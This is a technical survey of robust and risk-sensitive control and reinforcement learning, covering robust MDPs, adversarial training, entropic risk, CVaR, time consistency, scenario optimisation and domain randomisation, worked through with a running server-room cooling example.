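Light cooling is the best choice under the ordinary Bellman equation and heavy cooling is the best under the robust one, so the new robust value of the normal state is 5.2. Light cooling loses under the robust equation because there are too few trials to estimate its probability of a hot outcome precisely. If 200 trials had produced 20 hot outcomes, the estimate would still be 0.10, but the top of the range would fall to 0.15 and light cooling would again be the best choice, with a worst-case cost of 4.5. To complete the backup, the designer repeats the robust calculation for the hot state and then moves to the preceding time step.

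With many possible next states, nature shifts probability from the better ones to the worse ones until it reaches the edge of the set. Nilim and El Ghaoui advise against giving each probability its own interval, because such sets can describe statistical error badly and lead to very cautious policies. They instead use relative entropy to measure distance from the data. Nature's problem then reduces to finding a single number, which can be done by repeatedly halving an interval. For N steps and an accuracy of ε, the whole calculation takes only about log(N/ε) times as long as the ordinary one.

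Building the uncertainty set from data also provides a performance guarantee. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem use a recorded history of the process to construct a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. They then seek the policy with the best worst-case expected cost over that region. With at least the chosen probability, the policy's true expected cost will be no higher than the calculated worst case. Rigter illustrates the need for such a guarantee in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), noting that passengers and regulators are unlikely to be reassured that a self-driving car typically avoids crashes.

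Sometimes the designer doesn't know where to draw the boundary of the uncertainty set. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, study a version of the robust MDP in which nature may choose any transition probabilities but incurs a penalty for moving away from the nominal ones. If the penalty is zero inside some boundary and infinite outside it, the problem reduces to the ordinary robust MDP. The H-infinity game also uses a soft penalty, which penalizes the disturbance by γ² per unit of energy.

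### Why nature has to choose independently

The robust Bellman equation computes the worst case one step at a time. This is valid if nature's choice for one state, action and time never restricts its other choices. Iyengar calls this property rectangularity, following the economists Epstein and Schneider, and describes it as "a sort of independence assumption". If nature picks a 28% chance of overheating under light cooling today, it can still pick any permitted probability for every other state and action, and a different one for light cooling tomorrow.

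The worst total cost then splits into the cost of this step and the worst cost of everything after it, so the designer can solve a small problem for each state and action instead of one large one. Iyengar proves that, under this assumption, the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer and the controller loses nothing by choosing its action from the current state and time alone, without randomising.

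But errors in real plants often have a common cause. Suppose a technician has set a valve wrongly, so that the server room gets too little cold air on either the day shift or the night shift, and nobody knows which. The chance of overheating is 0.3 on the bad shift and 0.1 on the other, and overheating costs 10. Whichever shift is bad, a day and a night together have an expected cost of 4. With a rectangular set, nature can choose 0.3 for both shifts, which raises the expected cost to 6. The designer would then sacrifice performance to guard against a valve that is wrong in both directions at once. Engineers who ignore the structure of Δ make the same mistake, as in Recht's example of the two channels.

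If the set keeps the link between the shifts, the step-by-step method stops working, because nature's best choice for the day now depends on what the controller does at night. Over many steps, the expected cost contains long products of transition probabilities. If the same unknown appears in every factor, the cost becomes a high-degree polynomial that can have several peaks. With one unknown, a designer could still test a grid of values, but each further unknown multiplies the size of the grid. The controller's problem also becomes harder, because an overheated day is evidence about the valve, and the best policy may need to depend on that evidence.

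A similar difficulty arises over time, because statistical methods suit a plant whose probabilities are unknown but fixed, while the tractable game lets nature change them at every step. Nilim and El Ghaoui write that the fixed game "seems to be hard to solve", so they solve the changing one and use its cost as an upper bound on the fixed game's cost. With discounting, the gap between the two costs shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. Iyengar also finds it less troubling to let nature change the probabilities when the controller must use the same rule at every step. These results don't help with the valve, because its errors are also linked across states.

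### Learning to play the game

Listing every state is impossible for most robots. The state of the simulated Half-Cheetah has 17 numbers, and a table with only ten values for each would need 10¹⁷ entries. Morimoto and Doya instead proposed learning the H-infinity game by trial and error, in work first presented in 2000 and expanded in a 2005 journal article. They warned that the disturbance from a model error can be strongly correlated, so designing for independent Gaussian noise may not protect against it.

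In terms of costs, their method looks for a value function V that satisfies

V(x)/τ = min over u, max over w of [ c(x, u) − γ² w² + V′(x) f(x, u, w) ]

where f is the rate at which the state changes, V′ is the slope of V, and τ sets how far ahead costs matter. This is a form of the Isaacs equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the backward calculation in the H-infinity game. A "critic" estimates V, an "actor" chooses the control and a "disturber" chooses w. The actor and the disturber each add a little random noise to their outputs. If the cost, less the charge for w, turns out lower than the critic's estimate, the actor shifts towards the noise it has just tried and the disturber shifts away from its own. If the cost turns out higher, they shift the other way.

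Morimoto and Doya's method needs no model of the plant. They tested it on a pendulum near its upright position, where the plant is almost linear and the H-infinity solution is known. The learned controller and disturber came close to that solution, but learning began from a controller that already kept the pendulum stable, which made the test easier.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach with deep neural networks. They too treat model errors as extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the effect is like a force at each point of contact that opposes the motion. They consider it infeasible to list every parameter that might be wrong. Sampling all possible forces at random is no better, because there are far too many to cover. An adversary that learns can concentrate on the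 forces that do harm. The algorithm alternates between the controller, which they call the protagonist, and the adversary:

1. Give both networks random weights.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run the simulator with both policies acting at every step, and use the recorded runs to update the protagonist so that its cost falls. Repeat this several times with new runs.
3. Freeze the protagonist. Collect new runs in the same way, and update the adversary so that the same cost rises.
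4. Go back to step 2. Pinto and colleagues trained for 100 iterations on a pendulum and 500 on robots that walk, hop or swim.

While one player is being updated, the other is held fixed and treated as part of the environment, so any standard method for improving a policy can be used. The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist trained against a fixed opponent might adapt only to that opponent's behavior.

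The designer decides where the adversary's forces act. The adversary pushes on the foot of the hopping robot, and on the torso and both feet of the Half-Cheetah. Pinto and colleagues found that the hopper's adversary learned to push horizontally against the robot's motion when it was in the air, and to push upward when it was on the ground, which reduced the foot's grip. The upward push gives some support to the claim that forces can stand in for errors in friction.

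The designer also sets the largest force that the adversary may use. A limit of zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and too high a limit can make the task impossible. Pinto and colleagues liken this limit to the fraction α in CVaR, because a stronger adversary confines training to worse outcomes. They don't work out which force corresponds to which fraction.

The server room example shows how the alternation can reach the right answer. Both players use the payoff of the H-infinity game with γ = 2, and each in turn finds its exact best reply. The controller begins with the LQR gain of 0.618. The adversary's best reply is to add 0.35 degrees of heat for each degree the room is too warm. The controller responds by raising its gain to 0.84, which reduces the adversary's best reply to 0.13. The controller's next two gains are 0.72 and 0.78, and its gains continue to alternate above and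 below 0.758, the solution of the game, as they converge to it.

With γ = 1.5, the same procedure fails at the first reply. The LQR controller amplifies disturbances by a factor of up to 1.90, which exceeds γ, so the adversary's payoff grows without limit as the disturbance grows, even though the game has a solution at a gain of 0.932. Training neural networks doesn't produce exact best replies, and alternating training is often unstable.

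### Changing what the adversary can do

Later work keeps the two players but changes what the adversary can do. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) uses almost the same alternation for small unmanned aircraft. Its practical argument is that a policy trained against random disturbances often needs large amounts of data to become robust.

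Some adversaries interfere with the controller's actions. Tessler and colleagues define two versions, and *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020) uses another, which multiplies the adversary's action by a factor α and adds it to the action of a robot arm. The designer doesn't have to choose where forces should act, and α limits the adversary's effect. But this method narrows the kinds of error that the adversary can imitate. A change to the cooling command in the server room has the same effect as extra heat from the servers, but no change to a walking robot's motor commands has quite the same effect as a shove to the torso. *Taming the Adversary* similarly argues that perturbing actions is better suited to modelling uncertainty about actions than lasting disturbances to the dynamics.

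An adversary can also alter what the policy observes. The method in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning through Active Construction of Physically-Plausible Perturbations* (2017) calculates harmful changes to the policy's input during training and allows only those that could physically occur.

Several variants change how the adversary is trained. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) pairs a risk-averse protagonist with a risk-seeking adversary. In its example, one program drives a car and another tries to slow or crash it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains a group of adversaries and updates only the most harmful few, because averaging over the whole group may make the policy less robust.

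Another group of methods uses H-infinity control to limit the adversary. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) sets up the H-infinity game for a quadrotor and learns it with deep networks. In *Taming the Adversary*, the adversary maximises the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated disturbance energy. If a linear plant with quadratic cost starts at its target, doubling every disturbance multiplies both quantities by four and leaves the ratio unchanged, so the adversary has to find disturbances that do more damage per unit of energy.

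Rigter uses the model of the plant as the adversary instead of adding a separate one. The designer has a fixed set of recorded data and can't collect more. The method learns the model from these data, then adjusts it to predict worse outcomes for the policy, which discourages the policy from taking actions that the data don't cover. This combines the two routes, since the adversary again chooses transition probabilities, but the model is a neural network instead of a table.

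### What carried over from robust control

Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the minimax game, the idea of an uncertainty set and the value function, but left out much of the analysis that made robust control useful to engineers.

| Part of robust control | Robust MDP | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Game against an opponent | Nature chooses transition probabilities | A second policy chooses forces, actions or observations |
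| Uncertainty set | Stated for each state and action, often from data | A limit on the perturbation, or a charge for it |
| Value function | Exact, by working backwards | Estimated from simulated runs |
| Guarantee | Holds if the true probabilities are in the set | None in general |
| Bounds that depend on frequency | None | None |
| Errors with a common cause | Lost under rectangularity | Only through the choice of what the adversary can perturb |

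The missing guarantee matters most for learned adversaries. An H-infinity bound covers every disturbance of finite energy, whereas a trained policy has coped only with the adversaries it met in training. The cost those adversaries cause is only a lower bound on the worst possible cost, because a better adversary may exist. *Taming the Adversary* acknowledges that its ratio carries no formal H-infinity guarantee, since it measures one controller against one adversary. In *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019) note that Morimoto and Doya did not analyze their learning algorithms theoretically, and describe the work of Pinto and colleagues as empirical. They also explain that the H-infinity bound is hard to impose when a learning algorithm has no model, because it is a condition on every frequency. By contrast, safe reinforcement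 learning usually constrains costs that add up over time.

A limit on force also differs from the bound in the small-gain theorem. If the server room's coefficient is 0.2 too high, the error adds 0.2 times x in heat. An adversary that can add at most one degree per step can reproduce this error only while the room is within five degrees of its target. The small-gain theorem doesn't have this restriction because it allows errors that grow as the room gets hotter.

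Control engineers can also specify that a model is accurate for slow signals and unreliable for fast ones, which is how the server room passed the test for a one-step delay. Neither robust MDPs nor adversarial training has a standard way to express this. To cover late cooling, a robust MDP needs a set for each state that is wide enough to include whatever the late command might do, and such a set also includes many errors that no delay could cause. The adversary of Pinto and colleagues observes only the current state, so it can't reproduce an error that depends on the previous state.

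Some recent work tries to recover a safety certificate. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a value function that measures how far from failure the controller can stay under any disturbance within a given bound. The paper proves that the exact solution of the corresponding Isaacs equation identifies every state from which the controller can guarantee safety. The solution also provides a test for each proposed action, so a safety filter can make the smallest correction needed. For a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, a neural network learns the value function through adversarial training. The proof applies only to the exact function, so the filter's reliability depends on how closely the network approximates it.

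### Early use in AI safety

Two well-known research agendas in AI safety made little use of these ideas. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), divides the study of robust AI into verification, validity, security and control, where "control" means people's ability to correct an AI system once it is operating. Control engineering appears mainly under verification, where the agenda mentions adaptive control as relevant to systems whose surroundings the designer only partly knows.

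*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), discusses safe exploration, the problem of letting a system try new actions without causing a disaster. It suggests replacing expected reward with criteria that guard against rare catastrophes, including worst-case performance, and notes that researchers had not yet tested these methods with deep neural networks. Pinto and colleagues published their adversarial training experiments the following year.

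## The case for penalising risk

In a worst-case design, an event that happens every week counts the same as one that happens once in a thousand years, as long as both are in the uncertainty set. Minimising expected cost has the opposite fault, because a rare disaster hardly changes the average. Penalising risk is a compromise between the two. The designer keeps a single probability model of the plant and chooses a risk measure, which turns the distribution of the total cost C into one number and gives high costs extra weight. One parameter sets how much extra weight they get, and the designer doesn't need to specify an uncertainty set.

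The approach suits systems that can't avoid every bad outcome. Wang and Chapman use the example of a city's stormwater system, which overflows in a large enough storm whatever the controller does. Minimising the probability of an overflow isn't enough, since it ignores how much sewage escapes. Chapman (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Safety Analysis and Control for Trustworthy Autonomy*, came to the subject after using worst-case methods to schedule breast-cancer drugs. She concluded that engineers needed less conservative methods that were still protective. Rigter gives the example of an aggressive treatment that works best for most patients but harms a few. He suggests letting each patient choose, since some would accept that risk and others wouldn't.

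### Entropic risk and CVaR

The bet from the opening section costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so its mean cost is 1. Its entropic risk, (1/θ) log E[exp(θ C)], averages exp(θ C), then takes the log and divides by θ to return to units of cost. With θ = 0.1, exp(θ C) is 1 for a cost of 0 and 2.718 for a cost of 10. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.718 = 1.172, so the entropic risk is 10 × log 1.172 = 1.59. A controller with this θ would accept a guaranteed cost of up to 1.59 to avoid the bet.

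For small θ, entropic risk is roughly the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. The bet has a variance of 9, so the approximation gives 1.45 at θ = 0.1, which is fairly close. At θ = 0.5 it gives 3.25, but the true value is 5.5. Wang and Chapman had not seen a paper that bounds this error for an autonomous system. In their experiments, greater risk aversion didn't always reduce the variance.

CVaR is the mean cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.2, the worst fifth of outcomes consists of the 10% that cost 10 and another 10% that cost nothing, so the CVaR of the bet is 5. With α = 1 it is the mean, and with α at 0.1 or below it is 10, the worst case. A second formula gives the same values and is easier to optimise:

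CVaR = min over s of [ s + (1/α) E[max(C − s, 0)] ]

Here s is a threshold, and the part of the cost above s is multiplied by 1/α. For the bet with α = 0.2, the best threshold is s = 0, which gives 0 + 5 × 1 = 5.

Entropic risk and CVaR can weigh rare events very differently. The last column below describes a second bet that has the same mean and loses 1,000 with probability 0.001.

| Measure | 10 with probability 0.1 | 1,000 with probability 0.001 |
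|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 10 | 20 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 931 |
| Worst cost | 10 | 1,000 |

CVaR with α = 0.2 does not distinguish between the two bets, because it averages over the worst fifth of outcomes and the disaster is a tiny part of that fifth. The entropic risk of the second bet is close to its worst-case cost. A value of the entropic risk parameter θ that is mild for costs around 10 is extreme for costs around 1,000, whereas α is always a fraction of cases. Wang and Chapman think this plain meaning has helped make CVaR popular.

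### The exponential Bellman equation

Entropic risk was the first risk measure used in control because it is easy to compute. Ronald Howard and James Matheson solved the entropic-risk problem for MDPs with finitely many states in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). David Jacobson solved it for linear plants with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise in 1973, and Peter Whittle later extended this to controllers that must estimate the state.

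The calculation works because the exponential of a sum is a product. Costs that the controller has already paid multiply exp(θ C) by a fixed factor, which is the same for every action still available, so the controller can forget them. If V(s) is the lowest entropic risk of the costs from state s onwards, then

V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + (1/θ) log Σ p(s′) exp(θ V(s′)) ]

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with the average over next states replaced by their entropic risk. Writing W(s) for exp(θ V(s)) removes the logarithm:

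W(s) = min over a of [ exp(θ c(s, a)) Σ p(s′) W(s′) ]

In the one-number server room, the LQR gain was 0.618 at every noise level, but minimising entropic risk per step makes the gain depend on the noise. With Gaussian disturbances of variance 1 and θ = 0.125, the gain rises to 0.758, the same as in the H-infinity game with γ = 2. Doubling the variance has the same effect on the gain as doubling θ. With variance 1, if θ reaches 0.25, a point Whittle called "neurotic breakdown", the criterion is infinite for every controller, because the exponential grows faster than the Gaussian probabilities of large disturbances shrink.

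Discounting also complicates risk-sensitive control. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* cite Whittle's view that the right solution depends on what the discount means. If each step's cost is weighted at 90% of the previous step's, and the discount goes inside the exponential, then by step 50 the controller acts as if θ were about 0.5% of its original value. It becomes almost risk-neutral even if the plant hasn't changed.

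### Coherent measures

In 1999 Philippe Artzner and three colleagues, who were studying financial risk, proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have. They called a measure with all four coherent:

- If one cost is never lower than another, its risk is not lower either.
- Adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds that amount to the risk.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
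- The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Several familiar measures fail at least one of these properties. The mean plus twice the variance is 19 for the bet, so a controller that minimised it would choose a certain cost of 15 over a bet that can never cost more than 10. Value-at-risk, the cost that outcomes exceed with probability at most α, fails the last property. With α = 0.1 it is zero for the bet, but two independent copies have a 19% chance of costing something, so their combined value-at-risk is 10. Entropic risk fails the doubling property. At θ = 0.1, a cost of 20 with probability 0.1 has an entropic risk of 4.94, more than three times that of the original bet, so a designer who changes the units of cost has to change θ as well.

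CVaR has all four properties. Any coherent measure equals the worst-case expected cost over some family of probability distributions. However, CVaR is sensitive to errors in the data. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove that an arbitrarily small contamination of the probabilities can change CVaR, and a wide class of other coherent measures, by any amount. If one record in a thousand wrongly shows a cost of 10,000, the CVaR of the bet at α = 0.2 rises from 5 to 55, while its value-at-risk stays at zero. Shapiro and Li note that some authors consider this sensitivity an advantage, because such a record might reflect a real disaster. Neither measure is safe for a designer who can't tell faulty records from real disasters.

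### Plans that the controller later abandons

CVaR also causes a problem when decisions come one after another. Suppose the server room's fan fails with probability 0.2. If it fails, the controller can order a repair at a cost of 3, or carry on without one and accept the earlier bet, a 10% chance of a cost of 10. If the fan works, there is no cost. The controller minimises CVaR with α = 0.2.

Before anything happens, carrying on without a repair has a total cost of 10 with probability 0.02 and zero otherwise. Its CVaR, the mean of the worst fifth of outcomes, is 0.02 × 10 / 0.2 = 1. A plan to repair costs 3 with probability 0.2, so its CVaR is 3. Carrying on has the lower CVaR, so it is the best plan.

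Once the fan fails, carrying on has a CVaR of 5, while the repair costs 3. A controller that recalculates at this point chooses the repair and abandons its plan, even though the plan already allowed for the failure. A policy is time consistent if it is optimal at the start and remains optimal at each later step.

The reversal comes from applying the same α to a smaller set of possibilities. At the start, the worst fifth of outcomes was every case in which the fan fails, so the plan minimised the average cost over those cases. After the failure, the worst fifth is only a fifth of those cases. Using entropic risk avoids this reversal. With θ = 0.5, the repair has the lower entropic risk both before the failure (1.06 against 2.75) and after it (3 against 5.5). Cases in which the fan works contribute the same amount to E[exp(θ C)] under both plans, so the choice that is best after a failure is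 also best at the start.

### Nested measures and enlarged states

One solution is to build time consistency into the measure. In 2010 Andrzej Ruszczyński developed dynamic programming for risk measures that apply one step at a time. For costs Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ the nested measure is

Z₁ + ρ₁( Z₂ + ρ₂( Z₃ ) )

where each ρ measures the risk of the next step given the present state. The controller works backwards, as in the ordinary Bellman equation, with ρ in place of the average. For the fan with CVaR at both steps, the risk after a failure is the smaller of 3 and 5, so the controller plans a repair and sticks to it. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, point out that under mild conditions every time-consistent measure must have this nested form.

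Nested CVaR loses the plain meaning of CVaR. At the start, the nested risk of carrying on without a repair is 5, which is the mean of the worst 4% of outcomes, not of the worst 20%. Caution also accumulates over time. A hundred independent copies of the bet, one at each step, have a mean total cost of 100. The worst fifth of totals averages about 144, but nested CVaR adds 5 at every step and reaches 500, because it treats every step as one of the worst. Entropic risk with θ = 0.1 gives 159 whether nested or not. Wang and Chapman worry that nested measures are hard to relate to any particular safety requirement, which could limit their use in checking a system's behaviour.

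Choosing a better coherent measure doesn't solve this problem. Shapiro and Li recall a known result that, among coherent measures that depend only on the cost distribution, only the mean and the maximum can be split into one-step measures of the same kind.

The other solution is to keep ordinary CVaR and have the controller track its past costs. For a fixed threshold s, the second formula for CVaR is an ordinary expected cost, so the controller needs only the present state and how much of s its past costs have used up. We can therefore solve an ordinary MDP with this extra number in the state, then search for the best s. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott proved this in *Markov Decision Processes with Average‐Value‐at‐Risk criteria* (2011), where "average value-at-risk" is another name for CVaR. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* extends the method to many other utility functions.

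With the fan, the best threshold is zero. The controller stores this threshold, carries on after a failure, and achieves the planned CVaR of 1. This commits the controller to its original plan, but an operator who sees the failed fan and wants the lowest CVaR from then on will still prefer the repair. Shapiro and Li show that a designer can choose the later risk measures so that a given policy counts as time consistent, provided that no other policy is uniformly better. Their construction compares the policy with each alternative only on outcomes where the policy is no worse. The construction is valid, but it makes time consistency easy to claim, and an operator may not accept those later measures.

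The extra number also makes the calculation slower. Wang and Chapman compared run times for a thermostat and a stormwater system. For the thermostat, the calculation took 2 minutes with entropic risk and 25 minutes with CVaR. For the stormwater system, which has two state variables, it took 10 minutes with entropic risk and 136 hours with CVaR, on 30 processor cores. They hadn't tuned their code for speed, so the ratios are only a rough guide.

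Either the ordinary CVaR plan or the nested one can have the lower expected cost, depending on the problem. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses a three-stage problem to argue that the nested plan has the lower expected cost. The fan is a counterexample, because the ordinary plan has an expected cost of 0.2 and the nested plan 0.6.

### Learning to avoid risk

A policy-gradient method runs a policy many times and adjusts its parameters so that costly runs become less likely. The standard version weights each run's contribution to the update by its cost. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) studies a version for entropic risk, which weights each run by the exponential of θ times its cost. With θ = 0.1, a run that costs 10 gets 2.7 times the weight of a run that costs nothing. With θ = 0.5, it gets 148 times the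 weight, so a few bad runs can dominate an update. The paper also gives an actor-critic method, whose critic learns W from the product form of the Bellman equation one transition at a time, so it doesn't have to wait for a run to finish.

For CVaR, the gradient follows from the formula with the threshold:

gradient of CVaR = (1/α) E[ max(C − s, 0) × gradient of log p(run) ]

where s is the best threshold for the present policy and p(run) is the probability that the policy produces that run. Take 100 runs with α = 0.2. The algorithm ranks them by cost and sets s at about the 20th worst. The runs above s push in proportion to how far they exceed it, and the other 80 don't contribute at all, so the method needs more data than the standard one.

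Minimising CVaR alone gives no incentive to improve ordinary runs. Rigter shows that several policies can share the lowest possible CVaR and still differ in expected cost. For an MDP known exactly, he gives an algorithm that finds which of these policies has the lowest expected cost.

A third kind of method learns the whole distribution of future cost for each state and action, usually as a list of quantiles. After each transition, the learner adds the cost of the step to a sample from the predicted distribution at the next state, and compares the result with its current quantile estimates. If the result is above the estimated 90% quantile, that estimate moves up by 0.9 of a small step; otherwise it moves down by 0.1 of that step. The estimate settles where 10% of results are above it. The controller can then calculate the CVaR of each action from its quantiles and pick the action with the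 lowest CVaR, and a designer can change α without retraining from scratch.

This is convenient but brings back the problem with the fan. A controller that minimises the CVaR of the remaining cost in each state will choose the repair after a failure, so its CVaR from the start is 3, although a CVaR of 1 was achievable. In general, such a controller minimises neither ordinary CVaR nor the nested version. Distributional methods can avoid this by tracking how much of the threshold has been used up. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (2021) instead bases its learning method on time-consistent measures with the recursive form.

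Nested measures are difficult to learn because one observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of an average, but in general not of a risk, which isn't a linear function of the probabilities. CVaR is an exception if the controller chooses a threshold along with each action. For other cases, Ruszczyński and Zhang define a new family of measures. The learner draws a small batch of N possible next states, calculates a simple risk measure on the batch, such as its largest cost, and averages this over many batches. With N = 2, the chance that at least one of two draws of the bet costs 10 is 0.19, so the average largest cost is 1.9. The designer treats 1.9 as the risk itself, not as an approximation to another value, so each batch gives an unbiased estimate of it.

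Their algorithm is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run cost of each action in each state. It describes states and actions by d features, so it doesn't need a table of every state, and it assumes that the risk of each action is a weighted mixture of d unknown risk measures. It also needs a simulator that can draw several next states from the same point. They prove a bound on the total extra cost during learning that grows with only the square root of the number of episodes. However, the bound also contains the factor N^(H−1), where N is the number of next states drawn and H is the number of stages in the task. This factor is 512 for two draws and ten stages. They tested the algorithm on an assignment problem with a known solution and a short gambling problem. The theory is careful, but it suits short tasks and provides little evidence yet about training a robot.

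### Chance and ignorance

The methods so far all take the model's probabilities as correct. In the coarse server room of the previous section, the robust Bellman equation favoured heavy cooling because light cooling had been tried so few times. Entropic risk favours light cooling for every θ, because heavy cooling costs 1.5 more and, by this measure, reducing the chance of an extra cost of 10 from 0.10 to 0.05 is never worth more than about 1.4. CVaR with α = 0.2 does favour heavy cooling, at 7 against 8 for light cooling, but its calculation doesn't use the number of trials. After 20,000 trials with the same proportions, CVaR would still favour heavy cooling, whereas the robust equation would switch to light cooling.

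Rigter separates chance in the system (aleatoric uncertainty) from ignorance about the system (epistemic uncertainty). More data reduces ignorance but not chance. The two also have different effects over many runs. If light cooling makes the room hot on exactly 10% of days, then the expected number of hot days in 100 is 10, with a standard deviation of 3. If the designer instead doesn't know the rate, and believes it is 5% with probability 3/4 and 25% with probability 1/4, the average is still 10%, so the risk on a single day is unchanged. But the standard deviation over 100 days rises to about 9, because the same unknown rate applies every day. Rigter therefore sees robust MDPs, which use expected cost within each model, as a natural choice when a policy will run many times and chance will average out, though for a single run chance matters as well.

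A risk measure can cover both ignorance of the model and chance if the designer describes the ignorance with probabilities. Rigter starts from a belief about which MDP is the true one and updates it as the controller observes the plant. His algorithm minimises the CVaR of the total cost, where a bad outcome can come from a bad model, bad luck or both. The state has to include the current belief, which makes the planning problem much larger, so the algorithm searches a tree of possible futures. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* also starts from a belief, but applies a nested risk measure to it so that the plan is time consistent.

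These methods require the designer to supply a prior belief instead of an uncertainty set, but the prior has a similar weakness. If it gives no probability to a two-step delay in the cooling, no penalty on risk, however heavy, guarantees any protection from that delay.

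## The case for averaging over models or improving the model

A designer who can assign probabilities to models doesn't have to plan for the worst of them. Critics of minimax design complain that it sacrifices performance to guard against improbable models, and that finding the worst model may take an impractical amount of computation. Some would accept failure on a small share of models, some would aim for good average performance over many models, and others would put the effort into measuring the plant.

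### Nearly all models instead of all

An engineer can check a finished controller by drawing N models at random from a probability distribution over the possible plants and simulating the controller on each one. If the controller fails on more than a fraction ε of all plants, the chance that it passes all N tests is at most (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.05 and N = 270, that chance is below one in a million.

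Sampled models are a less obvious basis for designing a controller, because the design may fit those particular samples too closely. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi solved this problem in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (2006), for which Campi received a best-paper award, as the biographies in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (2026) record. Their method draws N models and picks the controller whose worst cost over those N is smallest. Let h be that worst cost, and let n be the number of quantities the designer chooses, counting h. If the cost is a convex function of the design for every model, then with confidence at least 1 − β the controller costs more than h on at most a fraction ε of all plants. In a simplified form, a sufficient number of samples is

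N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + n)

In the server room, the designer chooses the gain k and the bound h, so n = 2, and the cost is convex in k wherever the loop is stable. With ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, N = 40 × (13.8 + 2), which rounds up to 633. Only two of the sampled rooms, those with the largest and smallest d, determine k and h. Removing the other 631 would not change either value, so those rooms serve as tests that the controller has passed.

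The number of uncertain parameters doesn't appear in the formula. A box with 20 uncertain parameters has about a million corners to check, but the scenario method still needs only 633 samples if n stays at 2. *Scenario optimization with certificates and applications to anti-windup design* (2014) notes that finding a single energy-like function that decreases for every plant in the set, a standard robust design problem, takes an exponential number of computations.

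Sampling doesn't always make the design less cautious. If d is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, the extremes of 633 samples lie very close to those limits, and the method returns almost exactly the minimax gain of 1. Sampling helps more when the worst models are rare. Suppose that one room in 100,000 has d = 1.5. A gain that stabilises this room must be above 1.5, and a gain that stabilises a room with d = −0.5 must be below 1.5, so no minimax controller of the form u = −k x exists. But 633 samples have a 99.4% chance of including no such room, in which case the designer gets a gain near 1 that stabilises all the other rooms.

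A defender of minimax would point to the room that the samples missed. With k = 1, its temperature error grows by half at every step, so an error of one degree becomes 58 degrees after ten steps. The guarantee limits how many plants exceed h, but not by how much. It also assumes that real plants come from the distribution the designer sampled. Strict guarantees need many samples, because N grows in proportion to 1/ε. A limit of one failure in a thousand takes about 31,600 samples here. *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) praises the approach for avoiding the conservatism of robust design, but warns that such sample sizes are a serious burden for controllers that solve a new design problem while they run.

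### Averaging over simulators

Domain randomisation replaces the worst sampled cost with the average. The method began with vision. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, trace it to a 2017 paper by Tobin and colleagues, and OpenAI's *Generalizing from simulation* describes varying visual shapes in simulation to train a vision system that worked on a physical robot. Roboticists now vary masses, friction and other physical properties as well. The training loop is short:

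1. Choose a probability distribution for the simulator's parameters.
2. Draw a set of parameters and run the policy in a simulator that uses them.
3. Repeat with new parameters until there is a batch of runs, then update the policy so that the average cost of the batch falls.
4. Go back to step 2.

In domain randomisation, the policy usually doesn't observe the model's parameters, so it has to work across many values of them. The method needs only an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and every run provides an unbiased estimate of the average cost. Adding an adversary would mean training a second learner, limiting its strength, and dealing with the instability of alternating training. Fujinami and colleagues say that domain randomisation extends in principle to nonlinear plants because it needs only gradients, whereas their version of robust control requires computationally demanding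 matrix calculations even for a linear plant with a fully measured state.

The average is also less cautious than the maximum. If d in the server room is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, the three designs compare as follows.

| Design | Gain k | Cost if the model is right | Average cost over d | Worst cost over d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 0.618 | 1.62 | 2.08 | 6.22 |
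| Domain randomisation | 0.755 | 1.67 | 1.92 | 3.53 |
| Minimax | 1 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.67 |

Averaging over d cuts the worst cost by 43% and adds only 3% to the cost under the nominal model. The minimax gain cuts the worst cost further but raises the nominal cost by 24%. For an operator with hundreds of such rooms, the averaged design would give the lowest total cost.

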